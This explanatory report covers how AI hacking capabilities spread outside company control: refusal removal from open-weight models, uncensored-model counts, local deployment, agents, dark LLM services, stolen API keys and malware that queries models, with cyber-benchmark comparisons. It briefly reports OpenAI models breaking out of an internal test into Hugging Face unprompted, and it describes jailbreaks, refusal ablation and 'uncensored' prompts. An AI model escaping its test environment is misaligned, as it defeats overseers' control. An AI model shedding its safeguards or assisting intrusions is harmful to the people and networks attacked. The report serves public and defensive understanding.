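# How AI Hacking Capabilities Spread: Refusal Removal, Local Models, Agents and Dark LLM Services

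## What is spreading, and what did control by AI companies prevent?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can answer questions, summarise documents and write working code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on LLMs. An LLM that can help a programmer find a flaw in a company's software can also help an intruder exploit it, and since 2023 criminals, spies and political activists have tried to use LLMs this way.

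For most of that time, the strongest models ran only on servers that their developers or the developers' partners controlled. Every request passed through a company's computers, so the company could refuse it, watch for patterns of abuse across many requests, and close the account. People can now also get AI help with hacking through channels that lack one or more of these controls: open models with their refusals removed, models running on private hardware, software that lets a model operate attack tools, chatbots sold to criminals, and stolen access to the companies' own models.

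### Models and their weights

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on which more than 100 experts advised, describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers run huge amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

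Fine-tuning comes afterwards and costs far less. It is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which developers use to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse requests that it classes as harmful. This refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights, the same file of numbers that holds everything else it has learned, so anyone who can alter the weights can try to alter the refusals.

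Whether outsiders can do so depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner. Users type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program communicates with another. The software identifies itself with a secret code called an API key, and the company bills the key's owner. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Journalists often call these models "open source", although that term strictly requires more, including the training code and usually the data. Between the two, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the weights.

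A developer cannot take back model weights after releasing them. A download site can delete its copy, which puts off casual users, but it cannot delete copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. By July, people in the industry widely saw it as three to six months, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The July figure is closer to a common impression than a test result, but by either estimate, much of what only a company can offer today will be free to download within about a year.

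A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user sends to a model) that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* recounted in May 2026 that some users had done this by phrasing the request as a poem. Unlike refusal removal, which makes a lasting change to the model's weights, a jailbreak leaves them unchanged, so a company that notices the trick can try to block it.

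An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses its next action. The software that connects the model to these tools is called an agent framework, and it does not include a model.

### How well the three controls worked

A hosted model has refusals trained into its weights and separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Neither is reliable against a skilled attacker. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But on a hosted service, every attempt takes place on the company's computers, where the company can notice it.

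Monitoring is more than a back-up because it can show a pattern across requests. One question about how to scan a network looks much the same from a student as from a thief, but a week of requests about a particular hospital's network makes them easier to tell apart. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company, which makes Claude, investigates misuse. Leads come from detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners and public material, and investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. But each company sees only the activity on its own models, and attackers may use different companies' models at different points in an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

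AI companies also ban accounts for misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to study, so the total number of bans was higher. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and publicly reported between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure includes scams and covert propaganda as well as hacking. Companies also ban people by mistake. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of every kind and reversed 1,700 bans on appeal. None of these numbers shows how many abusers the companies missed.

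The fullest recent evidence of what these controls prevented, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is mixed. It covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that used Claude, a closed model with all three controls in place. Several of the attackers had stolen data from many victims before Anthropic cut off their access, and one activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. But a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The company also found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which it credits to additional safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion and can count only the misuse it detected.

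On this evidence, AI companies' controls often failed to stop a determined attacker at the outset. But they limited how long the attacker could keep using a given account, kept some of the strongest models out of reach, and left a record. Much of the public knowledge about AI-assisted hacking comes from the companies' own logs, which don't include people running models at home. For this reason, NPR found it difficult to establish how people use open-weight models at all. Counts of known cases therefore overrepresent the channels that someone can monitor.

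### Capability, willingness and access

Arguments about the spread of AI hacking often conflate capability, willingness and access. Capability is what a model can do, such as find a flaw in a given program. Willingness is its trained tendency to do so when asked, and the word implies nothing about an inner attitude. Access is who can send the model requests. A headline that criminals "have AI that writes malware" might reflect a change in any of the three.

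Refusal removal makes a model more willing to discuss computer networks but does not add to its knowledge of them. A stolen API key expands access, giving the thief the same model, with the same refusals, that the paying customer uses. Both can spread widely without any increase in capability.

The capability available outside company control also rises in other ways, mainly through the release of stronger open-weight models. Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, even if the stronger one is closed. Theft of a closed model's weights would be a third, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

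Agents fit this scheme less neatly. An agent framework gives a model tools without changing its weights. Strictly speaking, the model is no more capable, but the system as a whole is, because it can carry out some steps of an intrusion that the model alone could only describe.

Refusals and access need different remedies. Better refusal training changes which requests a model refuses, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen access key. Identity checks can limit who gets access, though they no longer help once someone has their own copy of the weights.

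### Which controls survive in each channel

When people run a model independently, the developer's rate limits, access controls and monitoring no longer apply (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). Trained refusals keep working until someone removes them, because they are part of the model file. The table below therefore lists local deployment (running a model on hardware the user controls) and refusal removal in separate rows.

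Dark LLM services are chatbots or model access sold or given away for criminal use. They need two rows of their own because some are wrappers, which pass customers' requests to another company's model under a new brand name, while others run an open-weight model on the seller's machines.

| Channel | Does refusal survive? | Does monitoring survive? | Can a company still close the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
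| Refusal removal | No | Only if a company hosts the altered model | Only if a company hosts the altered model |
| Local deployment | Trained refusals do; the company's filters do not | No | No |
| Agent framework | Depends on the model it connects to | Depends on the model it connects to | Depends on the model it connects to |
| Dark LLM service: wrapper around a hosted closed model | Yes, though the seller may use jailbreaks | In part: the company sees the seller's account, not the individual customers | Yes, the seller's |
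| Dark LLM service: open-weight model on the seller's machines | Only if the seller leaves the trained refusals in | No, except by the seller | No, except by the seller |
| Stolen access to a closed model | Yes | Yes, but under the key owner's name | Yes, one key at a time |

When access is stolen, all three controls survive in some form, but the second and third are awkward to use in practice. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner, because the activity appears to come from them. Cutting off the key also cuts off the owner, whose only mistake was leaving it exposed. Meanwhile, fraudulent resellers replace each key with a fresh one as it runs out.

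The row for agent frameworks has three "depends" entries because a framework removes no control by itself. The company can monitor what the framework does when it is connected to a closed model, but nobody is monitoring it when it is connected to an altered model on a home computer.

An invented example shows how the channels combine. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that is very good at crosswords but trained to refuse clues from newspaper prize competitions. Once the model is released, the developer cannot see who runs it at home or block them, but the model still refuses the prize clues. A stranger then removes the refusal and posts the altered copy, and other people repost it under new names. A retired teacher downloads one of these copies, runs it on her own computer and connects it to an agent framework. Each morning the agent opens the newspaper's page, fills in the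 grid, corrects the words that do not cross properly and submits the entry.

People who don't want to set up a model themselves can pay a monthly fee for a dark LLM service, whose operator runs an open model with its refusals removed. For the hardest hacking tasks, the operator may use a closed model through an API key that another business left in public code. The company running the closed model can still intervene. Its model may refuse the request, and its staff may notice activity that doesn't fit the business that owns the key. The open model no longer has these controls, but removing its refusals doesn't make it any better at hacking than it was at release.

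### From WormGPT to autonomous intrusions

The channels through which AI hacking capabilities spread opened over about three years. In mid-2023 a seller on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, the first dark LLM service to attract wide attention. OpenAI began publishing reports on abuse in February 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored comparably on several tests to o1, a closed OpenAI model. Early that year Xanthorox appeared on darknet forums. Its makers had built it for attacks and to run on private infrastructure. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By early 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an underground market in hijacked model access. Refusal removal had also grown. NPR reported that by May Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, listed over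 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. In July Sysdig described what it assessed as the first documented extortion operation that a language model carried out from start to finish. Perrigo reported that the same month OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face without any employee directing them. By September 2026 Anthropic judged that the autonomous method it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone.

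## How do open models lose their refusals, and how common is it?

Refusal removal works because developers teach a model to refuse only after pre-training, when it has already learned from security manuals, malware analyses and programmers' forums. This later training changes how the model responds to, for example, a request for a phishing email, but it doesn't delete what the model knows about emails or persuasion.

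Two studies showed how fragile this late addition is. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in several open chat models depended on one pattern in the numbers passing through the network, and that erasing this pattern suppressed refusal.

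Anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away or edit the part of the network that produces them. Training them away can be cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a large open model for under $200. Researchers are looking for ways to make refusals harder to remove.

### Counting the altered models

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched the site for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, that tend to appear in the names or descriptions of uncensored models. It also collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (project pages with their files), which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into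 original uncensored models, repackaged copies, merges of several models, harmful training datasets and false matches.

About 30% of the candidates were false matches. The rest included 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. An "original" here is a model whose refusals someone has deliberately weakened, so several originals can come from the same Llama release. A copy is a repackaged version of an already altered model. Usually the copier compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that the file fits on an ordinary computer.

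People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before an automated refusal-removal tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Removing refusals had previously required some knowledge of a network's internals. The number of accounts that had made at least one original grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs traced about 54% of the originals from early 2026 to it. If that share held across the whole period, about 155 originals a month came from elsewhere, well above the old average of 89. The tool may have produced some of these too, because 21% of all originals had no sign of how their makers had altered them. Output was also rising before the tool existed, and Sokhansanj found the strongest growth in the second half of 2024.

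All these figures come from a single pass by one AI classifier. 10a Labs did not check its decisions against human ones, or measure its precision (the share of flagged models that really were uncensored) or recall (the share of uncensored models that it found). The choice of classifier can matter. When five AI models judged whether 300 chatbot answers complied with a harmful request in Sokhansanj's study, their agreement with Sokhansanj's own judgement ranged from 68.3% to 99.7%. GPT-5 did best, which is mildly reassuring, but grading an answer is a different task from classifying a model by its description.

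### Who makes them, and why

In 10a Labs' data, 61% of the producers of uncensored models published only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of all original uncensored models. Producers generally start from whatever models are popular. Models of Chinese origin were the source of 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed near half. Most of these came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability rather than any preference for Chinese models.

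The makers' reasons are less well documented than their output. NPR interviewed the developer of one popular tool for removing refusals, who sees AI models as tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines. The developer objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which "creates a stifling intellectual climate", and also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

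Other reasons are more practical. Chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, and users complain. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without refusals can help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. A counterterrorism researcher said police might use one to simulate an attack. Some companies openly sell access to uncensored models.

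Many people seem to want uncensored models for sexual fiction. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the descriptions of 11,598 uncensored models for their advertised purposes. They found 3,446 that offered sexual or other adult role-play and 413 that offered offensive cybersecurity. Offensive cybersecurity is also a legitimate profession, in which companies hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

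The complaint about needless refusals is fair, but removing them this way also weakens the justified ones. A novelist who wants help with a murder scene ends up with a model that is also more willing to help with fraud. In Sokhansanj's tests, altered models complied more often in every category of harm. The argument about power is harder to answer with data, because it doesn't depend on the models being harmless. A person could accept that some criminals will benefit and still think it worse for a few companies to decide what everyone else may ask.

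### Why deleting the original achieves little

10a Labs' data includes 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies, an average of about 2.4 copies per original. If Hugging Face deletes an original after a complaint, any copies remain under other accounts, perhaps in other formats, and the site has to find each one. If it deleted every original in the data, 70% of the combined total of originals and copies would still be online.

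Each copy contains a full set of weights, so it works without the original. Compression does little to bring refusals back. When Lin and colleagues gave harmful prompts to a sample of compressed models, the models answered 68% of them without refusing, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

The average is 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are very unevenly distributed. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The other originals averaged fewer than two, so some may have none. Deleting an obscure model might therefore make it unavailable, at least on Hugging Face, but this is much less likely to work for popular models, whose removal would matter most.

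Copying is more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them describes itself as part of another's team. 10a Labs calls this the narrowest point in the supply. Removing all three accounts would eliminate about 4,200 copies, more than removing every original would. But the originals would remain, and someone else could repackage them with largely automated software.

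Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, including 936 uncensored copies. 10a Labs reports that further copies of these remain elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

Other websites also preserve the models. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for the 11,598 models in their study and found 3,826, about a third. Several smaller platforms routinely mirror Hugging Face to fill out their collections, so a model can spread even if nobody is interested in it.

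### Why the counts differ

NPR's figure of over 6,000 altered models is one of four published counts. They look inconsistent until one sees what each includes.

| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Uncensored models, copies, and models that never had refusal training | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching terms such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", with copies | 8,608 |
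| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one removal method | Over 6,000 |

Copies explain most of the difference. Nearly 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of other models. Leaving those out gives about 2,950, which is not far from 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. NPR doesn't specify whether its figure includes copies, but it probably does, because it covers only one removal method and is still well above 10a Labs' count of originals made by all methods. Two or three months of growth at 338 new originals a month would not account for that gap.

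The definitions also differ. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, so their total includes general-purpose models whose developers had never trained them to refuse. Sokhansanj's search terms probably caught some models that people had tuned for interactive fiction without changing their refusals.

Uncensored models are a small part of Hugging Face by any of these counts. The site hosted more than two million models when Sokhansanj collected the data, so the 8,608 repositories made up about 0.4% of the total.

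### Compliance is not competence

A label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's description, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe prompts on subjects such as election disinformation, fraud and criminal instructions. The modified models complied at least partially with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, though one unmodified model complied with 39%. 10a Labs quotes a figure of 74.1% for the modified models, which comes from an earlier version of the article.

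In a test more directly relevant to hacking, Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful prompts to 84 uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. On the malware prompts, the uncensored models answered without refusing 89% of the time, compared with 30% for the models with safeguards. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases that models use when they decline, and had two AI models rate how harmful each answer was. Neither they nor Sokhansanj tested whether any malicious code worked.

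Removing a model's refusals changes whether it attempts a task (compliance) far more than whether it does the task correctly (competence). A model that never declines to write an intrusion program may still write one that crashes or that attacks a flaw the target fixed years ago.

*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) reports a test on three small models. Editing out refusal raised their average score on legitimate security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50 out of 1, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Extra training on security examples raised the security score much more, to about 0.87. The evidence is thin because the test used only 60 prompts. The models had also refused only 17% of the security tasks before the edit, so there was little hidden ability for it to unlock. A highly capable model that refused most hacking requests could become much more useful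 to an attacker once its refusals were removed, even if its skill stayed the same.

Most altered models are probably much smaller than the strongest open models. In 10a Labs' data, the most common size was between 3 and 8 billion weights, which accounted for 41% of entries. Models of this size run on laptops and home graphics cards, but they are generally less capable.

### What the numbers reveal about crime

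10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software built on uncensored models. It found 1,643 applications and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and all the others as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The malicious group also included software for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a much broader category than hacking.

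About 37% of the applications were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. Few of the applications seem to have been popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of roughly seven each.

The number of new applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before the automated removal tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to a popular service for installing models at home. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models exist. If so, the later surge in uploads is weak evidence of how many people use the models.

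A smaller survey by Lin and colleagues found less malicious use. Two security professionals examined the GitHub projects that mentioned uncensored models, found 229 applications that used one, and judged 14 of them (6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, not hacking. The two surveys covered different periods and used different definitions, and the larger one used an AI classifier instead of human reviewers. Still, the gap between 6% and 25% is too wide to treat either figure as a measured rate of criminal use.

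Lin and colleagues found clearer signs of criminal interest elsewhere. In 16,106 listings from three underground forums, they found 32 about uncensored models. Most advertised applications, and the rest offered advice on building them. They also confirmed that 52 websites ran on uncensored models. Ten of these offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 37 offered adult role-play.

These are minimum figures, because the forum search relied on the models' names and operators can hide them, as one role-play site did by relabeling its models. NPR reported that Alice's researchers also saw a forum user ask how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommend a removal tool. This evidence shows that criminals want such models and that some people supply them, but not how many attacks followed or whether the models made any difference to them.

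Upload counts are even less directly related to crime, since they measure the activity of the people who make and copy models. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads, but Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made them, and a user may download the same model again when setting up a new machine. For comparison, one ordinary open model had 38.4 million downloads by itself. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with nearly 20 million, was a general-purpose model released without safeguards, which developers can use to build many kinds of products.

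Download counts can also understate use, because one saved copy can answer any number of requests on a computer with no internet connection. The counts don't show whether someone uses the model to write fiction or malware.

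## What can be done with a model run on one's own hardware?

To run a saved copy of an open-weight model, a user needs a program that does the calculations and enough memory to hold the model. Free programs such as Ollama download a model and start it with little technical effort, so memory is the main obstacle. Models differ so much in size that "local" can mean a laptop or a rack of rented servers.

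### How much memory a model needs

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the computer has to read through many of the model's weights, so it needs to keep them in fast memory, preferably on a graphics chip. The memory they take up, in bytes, is:

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. A model with 8 billion weights (also called parameters), stored at 16 bits each, needs 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes (GB). Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts this to 4 GB.

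The table applies the formula to a typical small model, a medium-sized programming model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed.

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
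| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | A high-end gaming graphics card |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | One or two servers with eight data-center chips each |

These figures are minimums because the computer also needs memory for the text the model is working on. An agent that reads long files for hours can need a lot of this memory.

Few people will buy a server for hundreds of thousands of dollars to run Kimi K3, but cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. A rented server still counts as local deployment here because the user controls the model and its developer sees none of the requests. However, the cloud company knows who is paying and can switch the server off.

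### What compression costs

This kind of compression, called quantization, rounds the model's weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. To limit the rounding error, compression software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each, so that the 16 values cover only the range the group uses. Storing these scales makes real 4-bit files slightly larger than the formula suggests.

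Models seem to lose little capability at 8 bits. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). As a check, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics, and got the same results.

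Both tests consist of separate questions with short answers, and a small loss of accuracy could matter more in a long operation. If an intrusion takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 74% of its attempts, while one that is right 97% of the time would finish only 40%. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so the effect is probably weaker than this, but a heavily compressed model may still be worse at hacking than the original.

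### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They find the closed model that scored closest to the best open one and compare their release dates.

Estimates for 2026 put open-weight models about four to six months behind the leading models in general ability, well within the "less than a year" that Bengio and colleagues gave in February. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap with an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of around three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at four months, or 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's findings suggest a gap of about six months. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released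 the previous December.

CAISI borrowed its method from the study of school exams. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of solving a task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Unlike with a simple average, CAISI can compare models even if they did not all take the same tests.

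The most detailed comparison for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It reported results on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest called for ten years or more in the field. Models had five attempts at each task.

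The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end without help. One of AISI's ranges imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Models start with a foothold inside the network, which nobody is defending.

GLM-5.2 completed 11 of the 32 steps on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, a few weeks later, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The two institutes also asked the models to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets an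 attacker run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security lab Irregular, Kimi K3 handled long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the lab's harder set of problems.

Even when open models are only a few months behind closed ones, the difference in ability can therefore be large, especially just after closed models have improved quickly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

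By December, Moonshot's next open-weight model had performed comparably to a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close. There were too few attempts to establish which model is better. Neither completed the hardest range, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did.

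Epoch AI made its own estimate in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking tests and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model at the time.

| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
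| CAISI, July 2026, exploits and security puzzles | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026, index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

The estimates are close together for such different tests. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed and has since stayed roughly the same. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so their true ability may be slightly higher.

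None of the ranges had human defenders, and AISI doesn't conclude from them that either model could break into a well-defended network. But in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for a real program, the Firefox browser, into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

Open models are also cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on AISI's 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with V4-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, cost $1.19 but did not get as far. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in the December tests cost about $42. Someone who rents a whole server may pay more, especially if it is idle for much of the day.

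### Small uncensored models and large capable ones

The models in these tests are far larger than the uncensored models that 10a Labs found most often, which have 3 to 8 billion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning it has about 3 trillion weights, several hundred times as many as those smaller models. Someone running an uncensored model on a laptop is therefore using a much smaller model than the one that matched Mythos 5.

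Laptop-sized models are improving too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best closed models. That finding is more than a year old and concerns general ability. It may not hold for hacking, where long operations seem to favor the largest models.

The strongest open models need more hardware, but their refusals may be less of an obstacle to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. A developer may have good reason to allow exploit writing, since security professionals do it as part of their job. But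 allowing it means that counts of uncensored models leave out some of the open models that would be most useful to an attacker.

### What 293 days of scanning found

Nobody can survey computers that are offline or behind a firewall. But some people who run models leave them open to the internet, perhaps often without realizing it, and researchers can find those.

*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, is the largest such survey. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, conducted it with Censys, which scans the internet. Both companies sell products that help customers find or protect exposed systems. For 293 days, they looked for computers running Ollama that answered requests from outside. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so someone with control of each machine must have changed that setting. The researchers recorded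 what the software reported about itself, such as which models it had and how large they were.

The scans found 175,108 hosts (computers that answered) in 130 countries. Many were short-lived, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The total may count some machines more than once, since home internet connections often change address. The 23,000 figure is a better guide to how many models a stranger could depend on.

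The hosts were a mixture of home and business machines. By one classification, 32% were at the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the recorded compression formats were 4-bit. The typical exposed model was therefore much smaller than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and more heavily compressed than the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested.

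At least 201 hosts (about 0.1% of the total) used a standard "uncensored" prompt, a standing instruction for the model to disregard its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read only the prompts that hosts revealed. The count also misses many models with altered weights, because they don't need such an instruction. It therefore gives little idea of how many people run uncensored models.

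SentinelLABS is most concerned about the 48% of hosts that reported support for tools, which would let a model run code or use other programs. But many ordinary models support tools, and the owners of these hosts may not have connected any. The researchers also couldn't see what people asked the models to do. They couldn't classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, which would make it harder to find someone to contact about abuse.

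The sample probably underrepresents careful criminals, who have good reason to hide their own models. It is better evidence of how many unguarded models others can misuse. A stranger can send requests to an exposed host for free while its owner pays for the electricity, and some criminals hijack such machines for profit.

### Malware that uses a model

Most attackers who use AI have a model help them before or during an attack. A few have built malware (malicious software) that automatically sends requests to a model after reaching a victim's computer. Where the model runs affects who can stop the malware.

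In June 2025 Google found Russian government-backed hackers using one such program against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team named it LameHug, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the program posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents. The program then ran these commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

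The LameHug malware used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but accessed it on Hugging Face's servers, probably with stolen API keys, instead of running it locally. Its commands came from the model and were not stored in the malware, so cancelling the keys would stop it from getting new commands until the attackers supplied a replacement for the keys. Any company can cut off malware that depends on its servers in this way. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. Google did this before the malware was able to break into anything.

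An attacker could avoid this by having the malware run its own model on the victim's computer, but the model's size makes that awkward. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model that LameHug used would be a 16 GB download. It would run slowly on most office computers, and someone might notice. A smaller model would be easier to hide but more likely to write commands that fail.

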